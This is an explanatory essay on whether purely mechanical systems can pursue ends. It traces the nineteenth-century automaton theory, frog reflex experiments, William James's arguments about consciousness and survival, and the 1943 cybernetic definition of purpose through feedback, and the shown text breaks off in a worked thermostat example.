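# Can a purely mechanical system pursue ends? The automaton theory and the attribution of goals to machines

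## What did the automaton theory claim?

The automaton theory, a nineteenth-century account of mind and body, claimed that physical processes fully cause everything an animal or a person does with its body, and that consciousness accompanies those processes without affecting them. Philosophers now call this view epiphenomenalism. The biologist Thomas Henry Huxley and the mathematician William Kingdon Clifford made it famous in Britain in 1874. The debate that followed raised a further question, which philosophers still dispute: can a purely physical system, animal or machine, pursue a goal, or does a goal require an observer who interprets the system or a subject who experiences something?

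Much of the dispute over the automaton theory was about frogs. In 1853 the German physiologist Eduard Pflüger published an experiment that later laboratories repeated many times. *The Curious Case of the Decapitated Frog* (Klein 2016) describes the usual procedure. The experimenter destroys a frog's brain but leaves the spinal cord intact, hangs the animal from a hook, and touches its thigh with paper dipped in acetic acid. The frog wipes the acid away with a foot. The experimenter rinses the frog, waits five minutes, cuts off the foot it used, and applies the acid again. Typically the frog now wipes with another foot or rubs its thigh against a nearby surface.

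One can describe a frog wiping acid off its skin in terms of causes or purposes. In the causal description, the acid changes the molecules of the sensory nerves in the skin, the change travels to the grey matter of the spinal cord and out along the motor nerves, and muscles contract in a certain order. In the purposive description, the frog wipes to get the acid off, and when it loses one foot it uses another for the same job.

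Only the second description mentions the state that the wiping is *for*, which is skin free of acid. Such a state is an end, also called a goal or purpose. The wiping also leaves acid on the frog's foot, but that is only a result, since nobody supposes that the frog wiped for the sake of it. Activity is goal-directed when it is organised toward an end, though what this requires is in dispute. Teleology is the explanation of a thing or an activity by what it is for. Consciousness, or experience, is a separate matter. A creature is conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature, so a conscious frog would feel the acid sting.

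### From Descartes to Hodgson

The causal description began with René Descartes in the seventeenth century. Huxley (1874) quotes the main passages in *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History*. Descartes started with things people do without meaning to. You blink when a friend flicks his hand toward your eyes, even though you know he won't hit you. A man who falls from a height throws out his hands to save his head, without reasoning. Descartes thought that in such cases the danger acts on the senses, which act on the brain, which sends a fine fluid, the "animal spirits", down the nerves into the muscles. Since so much can happen in a man without his mind, he argued, the light from a wolf's body could be enough to set a sheep running. He judged that everything animals do resembles only what people do without the help of their minds, and concluded that there was no reason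 to credit animals with minds. He made an exception for people, because he held that the human soul could steer the animal spirits.

A century later, in 1738, Jacques de Vaucanson exhibited a mechanical duck in Paris that flapped, ate and apparently digested. Each wing had more than four hundred pieces. The digestion was faked (someone probably loaded the droppings before each show), but Klein notes that the duck seemed to bring physiologists closer to building a proof of Descartes's conjecture. Physiologists meanwhile worked out the reflex arc, the path from a stimulus through the spinal cord and back out to a muscle. By the middle of the nineteenth century, many of them explained a flinch or a blink without mentioning a soul.

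Descartes's exception for human beings then began to look arbitrary. The philosopher and psychologist William James, who later attacked the theory, credited the decisive step to the English philosopher Shadworth Hodgson, in *The Theory of Practice* (1870). In *The Principles of Psychology*, James (1890) reports that Hodgson compared events in the nervous system to the stones of a mosaic, and feelings to the colours on the stones. The stones hold one another in place, and the colours play no part in holding them. Hodgson also pointed out, as other writers did not, that if feelings cause nothing, they do not cause one another either. On this view, awareness of good news does not cause gladness. One brain event causes another, and the awareness accompanies the first while the gladness accompanies the second.

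Charles Bonnet, an eighteenth-century naturalist from Geneva, set out the theory before Hodgson, whom James (1879) credited with its earliest exposition in *Are We Automata?*. In a passage Huxley quotes, Bonnet imagined an automaton that copies every movement of a man, inner and outer, and then gave it a soul that watches these movements and believes it causes them. Bonnet offered this as a bold hypothesis. In the 1870s, its supporters added physiological findings that seemed to support it.

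### Huxley and Clifford in 1874

Huxley presented his version to the British Association at Belfast. He disagreed with Descartes on one point, since he thought animals probably do feel. He argued that consciousness is too complex to have appeared suddenly in humans without simpler forms before it, and that the lower animals have a less developed form of the part of the brain on which human consciousness seems to depend. But he thought a creature that feels may still be an automaton, and he called such creatures "conscious automata".

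He accepted causation in one direction. Anyone who runs a pin into himself can confirm that a change in the nerves produces a feeling. For causation in the other direction, from feeling to movement, Huxley saw no evidence. He compared the consciousness of animals to the steam-whistle of a locomotive: the engine makes the whistle sound, and the sound does nothing to turn the wheels. (The comparison is not perfect. A real whistle uses up steam that the engine could have used, and Huxley needed an accompaniment that makes no difference whatever.)

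His other comparison, with the bell of a clock, covers the possibility that animals have souls. The body would then be the clockwork, the soul the bell, and consciousness the sound the bell makes when the clockwork strikes it. The body would still cause consciousness, now through the soul, and consciousness would still have no effect on the body. Huxley then extended this account to human beings. He said the feeling we call volition is a symbol of the brain state that causes a voluntary act, not the cause itself. He thought this left people free in the only sense of the word he found intelligible. A greyhound off the leash that chases a hare is free because it does what it desires, even though light from the hare has caused both the chase and the desire.

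Clifford gave *Body and Mind* as a lecture to the Sunday Lecture Society on 1 November 1874 (reprinted in *Body and Mind with Other Essays*, 1891). He said that an automaton goes by itself once wound up, while a puppet needs someone to pull its strings. In his view, people go by themselves once they have eaten, so in that respect they are automata, though conscious ones. He suspected that the idea horrifies people because they think of man-made automata, where an outside maker determined what the machine would do.

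Clifford's main argument is that other people can observe and measure the state of a man's brain, but only the man himself can observe his feelings. He concluded that feelings are not part of the physical world, which "gets along entirely by itself", and that every step from light entering the eye to the hand moving has a mechanical explanation. He admitted that no measurement could rule out the brain creating a tiny amount of energy, which might leave room for the mind to act, but he thought there was about as much reason to believe this as to believe in a sky-blue peacock on the far side of the moon. Even if physical law were disturbed, he argued, the disturbance would be another physical fact accompanying the volition, not the volition itself. He considered the claim that the will moves matter to be nonsense rather than false.

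Huxley's and Clifford's doctrines differ, though James treated them as identical. Huxley held that the brain produces feeling, while Clifford held that physical and mental facts run in parallel and neither interferes with the other. Clifford also speculated, as Huxley did not in his address, that what an observer perceives as your brain is, in itself, your consciousness, and that something of the same kind, though inconceivably simpler, accompanies every moving particle of matter.

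Clifford exaggerated when he told his audience that, apart from this last step, all competent people who had considered the subject accepted the doctrine. A man who had believed for years that people are conscious automata replied in *Human Automatism*, a letter to The Spectator of December 1874, that he could count on one hand the men he knew who understood and accepted it.

### The frogs and the sergeant

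Clifford argued mostly from general principles. Huxley had cases, all of creatures that did complicated and useful things while apparently feeling nothing.

Huxley began with a man whose spinal cord is cut through in the middle of the back. The man cannot move his legs, and feels nothing if someone pinches or burns his feet. But if someone tickles his soles, his legs draw up as vigorously as before the injury. A frog with a severed cord behaves in the same way, and Huxley inferred that it too feels nothing below the cut. When acid is put on the skin of its side, the frog lifts the foot on that side and rubs the acid off. If that leg is held, after a while the frog brings the other one across its body and rubs with that. Huxley remarked that a whole frog that could reason could do nothing more purposive, yet he held that this frog "is not acting from purpose".

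Frogs with more of the nervous system intact did more. One that had lost the front two-thirds of its brain sat still until something touched it, but swam perfectly well when thrown into water. A frog without its cerebral hemispheres could live for months, perhaps years. It would starve if left to feed itself, but it swallowed food put in its mouth. When placed on a hand that slowly turned over, it crept to the edge, balanced there, and climbed onto the back of the hand. If a book stood between it and the light, it jumped to one side of the book when irritated, although it otherwise seemed blind. It croaked once each time a finger stroked a certain part of its back, and at no other time. The physiologist Friedrich Goltz had described these behaviors, and Huxley repeated the experiments with the same results.

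The human counterpart was a French sergeant called F. A bullet had fractured his skull at the battle of Bazeilles when he was twenty-seven. For four years he had led an ordinary life, except that every fifteen to thirty days he entered an abnormal state lasting fifteen to thirty hours. In this state he walked about, ate, smoked and went to bed at the usual time. He showed no sign of pain from pins or strong electric shocks, and he drank vinegar as readily as water. His physician, Dr Mesnet, concluded that touch was almost the only sense still connecting him with the world. When someone put a cane in his hand, he felt the handle, called out that there were at least twenty of them, went through the motions of loading a rifle and lay down behind a tree to take aim. On another occasion he wrote to his general recommending himself for a medal. Mesnet pulled away each sheet as F. wrote on it, until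 the page in front of him held only a signature. F. read this page over with moving lips and put in corrections where the missing words would have been.

Huxley conceded that nobody could prove F. was unconscious during these episodes. He claimed that the frog's case made it reasonable to suppose F. was, and that if mere mechanism can do this much, it may well do everything.

Huxley's cases are good evidence that some well-adapted behaviour needs no consciousness, but weak evidence for that last step, that consciousness does nothing where it exists. *Professor Huxley on Animal Automata* (1874), in the Spectator, pointed out that F.'s injury took away both his consciousness and his power to start anything new, leaving him to run through old habits. Nobody could tell whether he had lost his initiative because he had lost consciousness, or the reverse, or whether the brain damage had removed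 both directly. The article argued that Huxley needed an automaton that strikes out a new line of rational action without knowing it to be rational. Huxley's own frogs support the objection, since the one without hemispheres starves while a whole frog feeds itself. Even if some behaviour occurs without consciousness, it does not follow that consciousness has no effect when present, just as a boat drifting into harbour with nobody at the helm does not show that helmsmen do nothing.

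### The same frog, read the other way

Pflüger himself had drawn nearly the opposite conclusion from the acid experiment, and the English writer George Henry Lewes sided with him. Both men took purposive behaviour as a generally reliable sign of consciousness. Klein compares such a sign to a library catalogue card, which is good evidence that the book is on the shelf, even though the card sometimes remains after the book is gone. In human beings, consciousness seems to guide intelligent action. The headless frog's behaviour also looks intelligent, because the frog changes its means when the usual means fail. They inferred that some lower degree of consciousness must remain in the spinal cord.

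Huxley could cite the man with the severed spine, who reports no feeling in his legs. But the man reports with his brain, so if his lower spinal cord were separately conscious, it would have no way to communicate this. Huxley admitted that logic could not refute a belief in this separate consciousness. He replied only that nobody could prove it existed, and that something that never shows itself may be treated as nonexistent.

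James thought this stalemate unavoidable. Huxley and Lewes both assumed that nature makes no sudden jumps, but Huxley started from the unconscious spinal cord and worked up to the brain, while Lewes started from the conscious brain and worked down to the cord. With arguments from continuity, James wrote, "you can either level up or level down". Klein similarly concludes that the results of the later experiments fitted both readings. He says the dispute was settled only about a decade after James's book, when one set of intuitions led to more fruitful research than the other.

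### Three claims that come apart

Discussions of the automaton theory easily run together three claims that need separate support:

1. *Physical sufficiency*: every bodily movement has a physical cause that is enough to produce it.
2. *Idle consciousness*: consciousness has no effects.
3. *No physical ends*: nothing in a purely physical system is really for anything; things only happen in it.

The automaton theory claims that physical causes are enough to produce behaviour and that consciousness has no effect on it. Whether the theory also implies the claim about ends is a separate question, though critics often felt that it must. Huxley had once said that he would gladly let some great power wind him up like a clock every morning if that made him always think what is true and do what is right. Hutton, in *Professor Huxley as a Machine* (1870), replied that he could not even conceive how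 a mechanical action could be right. His chief concern was freedom, but he also inferred directly from an action's being mechanical that there was no standard it could meet.

Even if a brain event is enough to cause a movement, the feeling that goes with it may also cause that movement. The feeling may be the brain event itself, known from the inside, in which case it causes the movement because the brain event does. Or it may be something distinct that is also enough to cause the movement, as two stones may hit a window together when either would have broken it. To conclude that feelings play no part in moving the body, one has to add that feelings are not brain events and that movements do not regularly have two sufficient causes. Even then, feelings might cause other feelings. Hodgson's stronger conclusion, that they do not do even this, needs the further premise that every feeling comes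 wholly from a brain event.

Clifford put feelings outside the physical world and said that only matter influences matter. His closing speculation, that a brain is how a consciousness appears to an outside observer, undermines these premises. If it is right, it is hard to see how the brain could have effects while the consciousness had none.

Even if physical causes are sufficient to produce behavior, it doesn't follow that physical systems have no ends. That would follow only if an end had to cause something that physical causes do not, or if only a consciousness outside the physical order could have ends. If physiologists could trace every molecular step from the acid to the movement of the frog's second foot, the frog's spinal cord would still be arranged so that another limb does the job when the first cannot. A complete list of causes would not tell us whether this arrangement is enough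 for a real end or only resembles one. Huxley's own wording shows that the question was open, because he called the frog's action purposive but denied that the frog acted from purpose. These statements are consistent only if "purposive" describes a pattern in the movements and "purpose" means a conscious intention.

The claim that consciousness has no effects also leaves open whether a purely mechanical system can pursue ends. Huxley's greyhound wants the hare even if the wanting does not move its legs, so it has an end. James, by contrast, held both that consciousness has effects and that in a world of mere matter nothing would be an end, not even an animal's survival.

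## Is survival an end or only an outcome?

In *Are We Automata?* (1879) and again in the fifth chapter of *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), James argued that a purely physical description of an animal gives no reason to call its survival good. When a frog snaps up a fly, a physiologist could trace the nerve currents from its eye to its tongue, and add that frogs that snap at flies live longer than frogs that don't. But if he calls the snap *useful*, he has assumed that it is good for the frog to live, and James could find nothing in the physics that makes it good. "Matter has no ideals," James wrote. The carbon, hydrogen, nitrogen and oxygen in the frog follow the same laws whether they make up a live frog or a dead one.

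In 1890 James argued that, in physical terms, one can say only that *if* the frog is to survive, its organs must work in a certain way. That is a hypothesis about what leads to what, and an onlooker could equally work out how the organs would have to behave for the frog to die. Once a consciousness wants survival, the statement is no longer conditional: "Survival shall occur, and therefore organs must so work!" James thought that real ends come into the world only then.

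His example was a locomotive, which in working order runs in one way that we call right. If a pivot is bent, it becomes a different machine, which runs just as dependably in a way we call wrong. Either machine will pull its train through an open drawbridge just as it would into a station. An engineer who knew every force on the pistons could predict the crash, but it would be a failure because the passengers wanted to arrive, not because of anything in those forces.

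### What changed between the two versions

James's 1879 article explains why matter has no ideals. To call something good is to call it better than something else, so a standard requires a comparison, often between how things are and how they might be. A drop of water can't compare its present state with an absent one. The two states have to be brought together somewhere, and James called that place consciousness. In a footnote he denied that a magnet compares the filings in a machine shop when it draws out the iron, since there is no sign that it ever considered the brass. Anyone who replies that a raindrop might want to go back uphill is attributing a mind to it, which goes beyond physics.

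The 1890 chapter omits this argument and relies on the contrast between hypothesis and decree. It also omits a speculation that conscious effort trains the nervous system and that offspring inherit the training, which would have sped up evolution. Many naturalists then believed in inherited habit. The main addition is a reply to the physician Charles Mercier, who had said that nobody can imagine the idea of a beefsteak binding two molecules together. James answered that since Hume nobody has been able to imagine what binds *anything* together, so it is no harder to imagine ideas acting on molecules than molecules acting on each other.

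Both versions assume that consciousness lies outside the physical order. In *William James, Where All Consciousness Is Motor*, a 3:16 AM interview, Alexander Klein confirms that James regarded consciousness as non-physical when he was doing psychology. Someone who thinks that wanting *is* a brain process could accept nearly everything James wrote about ends and conclude that some matter, arranged as a brain, does have ideals. James's argument shows that a description that leaves out wanting may leave out ends, but not that a physical system cannot want anything.

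### Setting ends and steering toward them

James made two claims about consciousness that are easily confused. The first is that nothing is an end unless some consciousness makes it one. The second is that consciousness has effects, and steers the brain toward the ends it has set. Klein combines them into a single function in a book on James, arguing that consciousness evolved to regulate behaviour and does so by evaluating. But James knew they were separate. In 1879 he first described a consciousness that sets the standard, and only then asked whether it might also be "a fighter as well as a standard-bearer".

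Whether ends need a consciousness is a separate question from whether consciousness steers anything. Huxley could have accepted that his greyhound needed consciousness to have ends, while denying that consciousness steered it. Consciousness might also steer some animals toward ends they would have had without it, and a sunflower might have ends without feeling anything.

James reasoned that consciousness seems to grow more complex from oysters to people, that in this it resembles an organ, and that organs generally help their owners survive. This argument requires survival only as an outcome, because conscious animals could leave more descendants without anyone wanting them to. Evidence that consciousness steers behavior therefore doesn't explain what an end is.

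### Does natural selection set a standard?

James complained that Darwin's followers talk as if survival were an end that existed in the physical world and judged the animal's reactions. Natural selection produces survival but does not intend it, and survival is one physical result among thousands.

He seems right about this. Selection explains which traits remain. Waves also sort the pebbles on a beach, wearing away the soft ones and leaving the hard, but that doesn't mean pebbles ought to be hard. Animals reproduce, so the sorting can build up intricate organs over many generations, but it is still sorting. If selection did set a standard, it would be leaving descendants rather than surviving. Pacific salmon, for example, die soon after they spawn, and selection has favoured bodies that do this. Few animals can think of what they want as leaving descendants.

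James went too far, though, in saying that an animal's reactions cannot properly be called useful or hurtful unless some mind comments on them. Whether a reaction helps keep a frog alive is a physical fact that doesn't depend on an observer. Biologists can also define a trait's function by its history. *William James's Objection to Epiphenomenalism* (Klein, 2019) quotes such a definition from Elisabeth Lloyd and Stephen Jay Gould: a trait has the function of doing something if doing it raised fitness in recent evolutionary history and this explains why the trait is common. By that definition, a heart that doesn't pump fails to perform its function, regardless of anyone's preferences.

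These facts still give no reason to judge the whole frog by whether it survives rather than by how well it will feed the bacteria that rot it. Some later philosophers look for that reason in how organisms maintain themselves, a possibility James did not consider.

### From wanting to ought

Suppose that the frog does want to live. James wrote that survival then becomes "an imperative decree", but the word "imperative" overstates the change. The frog's organs already had to work in a certain way for it to live. Its wanting to live makes survival an end, so a leap that lands it in a snake's mouth is now a failure by its own standard. It doesn't follow that the frog *ought* to survive, or that someone who lets it die does wrong. An archer who aims at his neighbour and misses has failed at what he was trying to do, even though he ought to have missed.

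In 1879 James would have denied that there is any gap here. He held that whatever feels good is good, unless it interferes with something that feels better, and he called this verdict "an absolute fiat or decree". He accepted that, as far as physics goes, the brain of a suicidal maniac works as perfectly to its end as Bismarck's does to its own. A king would judge Bismarck's brain the better one, while a maggot would prefer the suicide's because it will supply a corpse. On this view, wanting something does create an ought, but only to the extent that it is wanted. James gave the example of an imaginary John Smith, where the command that Smith must prosper, whoever else perishes, has no standing once Smith's own cravings are gone. Anyone who thinks that some wants are bad in themselves needs a standard that doesn't come from wanting.

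It is also doubtful how many animals want to survive. James imagined a creature that makes survival its highest good and knows as well as Darwin which of its acts help it survive. A person in a lifeboat fits this description, but a mouse probably wants food, warmth and distance from the cat. If so, the mouse is conscious and has several ends, but its survival is only an outcome of getting what it wants. James allowed that people's aesthetic and moral standards sometimes override survival.

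### Whose comment counts?

In the 1890 chapter, James allowed that the "commenting intelligence" that makes a reaction useful or hurtful need not belong to the animal and might be "only ours or Mr. Darwin's". Taken at face value, this means a frog that feels nothing could act usefully as long as some naturalist cares about frogs, and the locomotive would have a right way to run because its passengers care where it goes. Different observers could assign different ends to the same thing, as the maggot and the king do with a brain. Anything could count as useful, even a landslide, if someone wanted the road shut.

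James probably meant to concede less. In the same passage he wrote that an onlooker can treat survival only as a hypothesis about the future, and that ends appear when a consciousness comes "into the midst". On this reading, observers may call a reaction useful for a result that interests them, but the result is the animal's end only if the animal wants it. This reading is better because otherwise Darwin's consciousness would already have supplied the end, and the animal's would add nothing. But James gave no argument for giving the animal's view of its own ends more authority than an observer's. A philosopher who thinks that all goals depend on an interpreter can accept his account of the locomotive and treat the animal as one more interpreter of its own behaviour.

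### Loading the dice

James's case for steering begins with a defect he saw in complicated brains. A frog without its cerebral hemispheres does only a few things, but does them reliably. A frog with a whole brain may respond to the same signal by leaping, croaking, sinking, swimming or swelling up without moving, and no physiologist can predict which. James inferred that a simple nervous system is reliable but responds to very little. A complex one can respond to tiny differences in its surroundings, but that sensitivity means a slight influence may produce the wrong response, much as a raindrop that lands on a mountain ridge may run down either side.

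James compared the acts of a complex brain to dice thrown forever on a table. Unless something loads the dice, the highest number will turn up no more often than the lowest. James thought that consciousness loads them by attending to whatever suits its interests, which strengthens some nerve processes and damps others. In his view, the brain supplies all the possibilities and consciousness "only alters the proportions".

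This argument treats sensitivity as if it were randomness. A chemist's balance responds to a difference of a milligram, and it tips the correct way. A brain might likewise respond appropriately to slight differences if evolution and learning had shaped it to. James admitted near the end of the 1879 article that, with better knowledge, the brain's instability might turn out to be compatible with its acting appropriately on average. This concedes most of the argument, because a brain that acts well on average has no defect for consciousness to repair. The 1890 chapter repeats the dice comparison but leaves out this admission.

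James also offered evidence from hesitation. Consciousness is faint when we act from habit and painfully intense when we can't decide, as before a dangerous leap. We would expect this if consciousness helps where the nerves are uncertain, but also if feeling is just an effect of conflict in the brain, like the squeal of brakes under strain. James considered something close to this objection in an 1879 footnote about suffocation. An unpleasant feeling follows when a nervous discharge is checked, so a defender of the automaton theory may call the feeling a mere symptom. James replied that this need not be true of feelings like hunger, which he thought had no connection with any movement, and that now-automatic reflexes may first have formed under the guidance of feeling. These replies show that his view is still possible, but they are not evidence for it.

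James's next piece of evidence was recovery from brain injury. An animal that has lost part of its brain behaves abnormally at first but more normally from day to day, whereas a locomotive with a bent pivot does not improve. James thought recovery would be natural if a mind noticed each error and worked to correct it. In 1879, however, he warned against urging the argument too dogmatically, since nerve currents might simply drain into other paths. By 1890 he granted that some of the recovery comes from inhibitions wearing off. The headless frog is also a problem for the argument. If it feels nothing when it wipes off acid with its remaining foot, nervous tissue can find a substitute for a lost part without feeling to guide it.

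The arguments from hesitation and recovery are open to a more general reply. James himself described the items in consciousness as the subjective aspects of nerve processes, so his opponent can say that a desire also has an underlying nerve process, and that this process steers behavior. James answered that people resist their strongest impulses, and that some even enter an asylum voluntarily to escape murderous ones. These cases show that a strong impulse can lose, but not that it loses to something other than another brain process.

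### Why does harm hurt?

The part of James's case that philosophers still discuss concerns pleasure and pain. Harmful things, such as burning, starving and suffocating, usually feel unpleasant, and beneficial things, such as eating when hungry and resting when tired, usually feel pleasant. James thought the exceptions, such as drunkenness, were experiences that are either not vital or not universal. If feelings affect behaviour, natural selection explains the pattern. James remarked that an animal that enjoyed suffocation enough to put its head under water would live for four or five minutes. If feelings affect nothing, as the automaton theory holds, an animal that loved being burned would still pull away from the fire and do as well as any other, so the theory gives no reason why burns should hurt.

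Robinson (2014), in *James's Evolutionary Argument*, calls the argument formidable but does not think it forces anyone to give up epiphenomenalism. He treats it as a comparison of explanations. What benefits us mostly feels good and what harms us mostly feels bad. Selection can explain this pattern if pleasure and pain have effects, but nothing explains it if they have none, so the hypothesis that they have effects is better. Such a comparison can still favor epiphenomenalism once the rival theories' other difficulties are counted.

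Epiphenomenalists usually reply that evolution also produces useless features, as by-products of useful ones. On this view, the brain states that drive avoidance are useful, and pain is a by-product of them. C. D. Broad anticipated this reply in 1925 and Frank Jackson made it in 1982. Mørch, in *The Evolutionary Argument for Phenomenal Powers*, thinks that it refutes a simpler argument by Karl Popper, who assumed that useless features do not evolve. It doesn't refute James's argument, because James asked why the by-product of a burn should be pain rather than delight.

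Klein adds that James knew about by-products and had a test for them. James thought the fear of heights was a by-product, since people differ enormously in it and paralysing panic does a climber more harm than good. The basic pains differ from this fear because practically everyone, in any culture, finds a gallstone worse than chapped lips and a broken limb worse than a pulled hair, and the worse pain usually goes with the greater threat to the body. Klein argues that biologists look for such complexity and precision in an adaptation. He compares the basic pains to the Australian triggerplant, whose column swings up and dabs pollen on a visiting insect. The column works only because its length and weight and the shape of the petals are exactly right, and only selection could plausibly have produced that.

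This is good evidence that selection shaped something in detail, but it may have shaped only the brain. The sounds of a heartbeat are intricate, closely follow the movement of the valves and are much alike in all healthy people, yet they are a by-product of pumping. If feelings depend on brain states in a lawful way, they could likewise inherit a pattern that selection gave to the brain states. The comparison does not explain why pain seems to suit running away, because heart sounds neither suit nor fail to suit the heart's work.

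### Psychophysical harmony

Philosophers now call this fit between feeling and behaviour psychophysical harmony. Scientific American's *Why the Mystery of Consciousness Is Deeper Than We Thought* explains the problem with "pain-pleasure inverts", imaginary beings who are physically just like us but feel pleasure where we feel pain, and vice versa. An invert stabbed with a knife feels great pleasure, which causes it to scream and run away. When it eats, it feels agony, which causes it to keep eating. Inverts would survive and breed as well as we do.

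If creatures were attracted by pain and repelled by pleasure, their feelings would have effects, as James wanted, but selection would still give them the wrong feelings. James had assumed without saying so that pleasure attracts and pain repels. Given that assumption, selection explains why burns hurt, but it can't explain why pleasure attracts and pain repels in the first place. *Psychophysical Harmony*, which defends an argument for the existence of God, argues that the usual evolutionary explanation of pain is correct as biology but presupposes the harmony that needs explaining.

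It also argues that a common cause in the brain would not be enough, using the example of a machine that prints words and makes sounds. If the machine always makes a crunching sound before it prints "HIGH", a shared mechanism would explain the pairing. If it makes a high note before "HIGH" and a loud one before "LOUD", a shared mechanism would explain why the sounds and words occur together, but not why the sounds match the words' meanings.

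Interactionism, physicalism and epiphenomenalism, the view James opposed, each rely on a link between pain and avoidance that they do not explain. Interactionists, who believe that mind and body are distinct and act on each other, need a law that pain causes avoidance, and the law could have been the reverse. Physicalists, who believe that feelings are physical, need pain to be identical with a brain state that causes avoidance, but for all anyone could tell in advance, that state might have been pleasure. Epiphenomenalists need a law that the states that cause avoidance also produce pain. Joseph Corabi raised this problem for James's argument, and Robinson and Mørch largely agree with him. The match between pain and harm therefore does little to favour interactionism or physicalism over epiphenomenalism.

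How likely the match is by chance depends on how one counts the alternatives. Mørch thinks the reverse match would be just as likely and that there are also neutral cases, which puts the chance of the actual match below one half. *Psychophysical Harmony* gives harmony without a designer an extremely low probability, partly because it counts many other kinds of fit, such as the fit between experiences and what people say about them. Using numbers it admits are artificial, it supposes that harmony is 50 times likelier if God exists, and that God's existence was at first one-tenth as probable as atheism. God's existence then becomes five times as probable as atheism (1/10 × 50 = 5). This result depends on how possible laws are counted, and there is no agreed way to count them.

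The Scientific American essay calls the appeal to God a bit of an overreaction. It suggests instead that some laws of nature may run from future to present, so that what happens now depends on what would bring the world closer to a goal, such as harmony between consciousness and behaviour. Nature would then have ends before any creature wanted anything, the reverse of James's view.

Mørch proposes that feelings produce their effects because of how they feel. On this view, pain makes a creature avoid things because of what pain is like, so a pain that attracted in the same way would be impossible. She concludes that James's argument is strong, but only as an argument for this view. Wright (2024) replies that her account also needs the thesis that the self has causal powers. In *Resolving the evolutionary paradox of consciousness*, Zietsch (2024) looks for an explanation based on associative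 learning, which he considers compatible with physicalism and dualism but not with epiphenomenalism.

One can also say that pain is bad only because the creature dislikes it. If dislike is a further feeling, we still have to explain why that feeling goes with avoidance. The puzzle disappears if dislike is simply whatever state makes the creature avoid things, but *Psychophysical Harmony* rejects this account because a disembodied mind with exactly a torture victim's experience would be in just as bad a state, even though it could not avoid anything.

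That objection is strong against the account of suffering but weaker against a similar account of wanting. A man can spend an hour wanting to catch a train while thinking about something else, and the wanting shows in what he does when he finds the road blocked. If wanting can be nothing more than that, having ends does not require consciousness, and a machine organised in the right way could have ends.

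## Can a machine's purpose be defined by feedback?

The physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow argued in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943) that some machines have purposes in the same sense that animals do, because signals from the goal correct what they do. Their proposal came out of wartime engineering, and the seven-page essay became a founding text of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

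Wiener and Bigelow had been trying to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device to forecast where an enemy plane would be when a shell arrived. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, reports that the project failed, but that it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as activity that narrows the gap between the present state and an intended one. Engineers call this negative feedback, and they had used it for a very long time. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a history of such devices, begins with a water clock from Alexandria in the third century BC and explains it by comparison with a toilet tank. When the water falls after a flush, a float sinks and opens a valve. The incoming water lifts the float, which shuts the valve. The water and the float affect each other, so the causes run in a loop. The feedback is negative because low water brings in more water. In positive feedback a deviation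 makes itself grow, as when a microphone is too close to its own loudspeaker and the sound builds to a howl.

### Looking only from outside

Rosenblueth and colleagues began with the rule that an investigator should compare the outside events that change an object with the changes the object makes in its surroundings, and ignore what it consists of and how its parts fit together. They called this the behaviouristic method. From the outside, a machine and an animal can do the same thing even though one is mostly metal and the other mostly protein and water.

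"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines behaviour as any change of an object with respect to its surroundings, and then divides behaviour into classes. Each row of the table divides only the class named first in the row above.

| Division | What decides it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Active or passive | Whether the object supplies the energy for what it does | A running cat is active; a thrown stone is passive |
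| Purposeful or purposeless | Whether one may interpret the behaviour as directed to a goal | A homing torpedo is purposeful; a roulette wheel is purposeless |
| Feedback or non-feedback | Whether signals from the goal change the behaviour on the way | A homing torpedo uses feedback; a snake striking at a frog does not |
| Predictive or non-predictive | Whether the behaviour anticipates where the goal will be | A cat runs to where the mouse is going; an amoeba just follows its source |
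| First-order, second-order and higher | How much the behaviour has to foresee | The cat foresees the mouse's path; someone who throws a stone at a moving target foresees two paths |

In "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow reserved the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled by feedback, a much narrower sense than usual. They also suggested that people may differ from other mammals partly because they are capable of higher orders of prediction.

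A snake's strike at a frog does not fit well into the classification of behaviour in "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943). The strike is over before a signal from the eye could reach the muscles and alter it, so the paper classes it as purposeful without feedback. But the paper also says that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, since some signal from the goal has to direct it at some time. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, suggests that the paper uses "feedback" loosely here. On this reading, the sight of the frog sets off the strike, whereas signals from a torpedo's target keep steering the torpedo. However, the paper describes negative feedback as correcting behaviour, which a signal that only sets off an action can't do.

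### The clock, the gun and the torpedo

Rosenblueth and colleagues rejected the view that every machine has a purpose simply because somebody built it for something. A roulette wheel, for example, is built to favour no number. A clock is useful and runs in an orderly way, but its movement has no final condition, since the hands pass twelve and carry on. A shooter can aim a gun at a target or fire it at random, and nothing in how the gun works favours a hit. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism, by contrast, turns when its target ship turns. They called such machines "intrinsically purposeful".

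They meant that pursuing a goal is part of how the torpedo works, not that the torpedo came up with the goal, which the navy gave it. Nahas complains that this is far from the traditional distinction, in which an organism's purpose is intrinsic and a knife's is extrinsic, because a maker or user gave it one. Under that distinction, the torpedo's purpose is also extrinsic.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines behaviour as purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", where a goal is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with some other object or event. If purpose depends on how someone may interpret the behaviour, it is hard to see how it could be intrinsic to a torpedo. Yet the paper also insists that the purpose of a voluntary act is a physiological fact. When you decide to drink from a glass, you choose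 to drink, and your muscles carry out the movement automatically. When an experimenter stimulates the motor area of your brain, you move without having chosen anything. These are claims about the inside of the body, which the paper's own method ignores.

One solution is to read "may be interpreted" as "may correctly be interpreted". Some feature of the torpedo must then make the interpretation correct, and feedback is the obvious candidate. If the ship changes course, the torpedo changes course to meet it, and would do so even if nobody were there to interpret its behavior. But then the definition should have mentioned feedback and left out the interpreter. Rosenblueth and colleagues admitted that the definition was vague, but kept the concept because they found it useful.

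### A heater that overshoots

A simple heater shows what feedback does and how it fails. Suppose that the room is at 12 degrees, that the target is 20, and that the heater can also cool. The error is the target minus the room temperature, so it starts at 8 degrees. At each step the heater reads the error and changes the temperature by a fraction k of it. This leaves

next error = (1 − k) × present error,

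and after n steps the error is (1 − k)ⁿ times what it was at first.

| k | Error at each step | Room temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8, 4, 2, 1 | 12, 16, 18, 19 |
| 1.5 | 8, −4, 2, −1 | 12, 24, 18, 21 |
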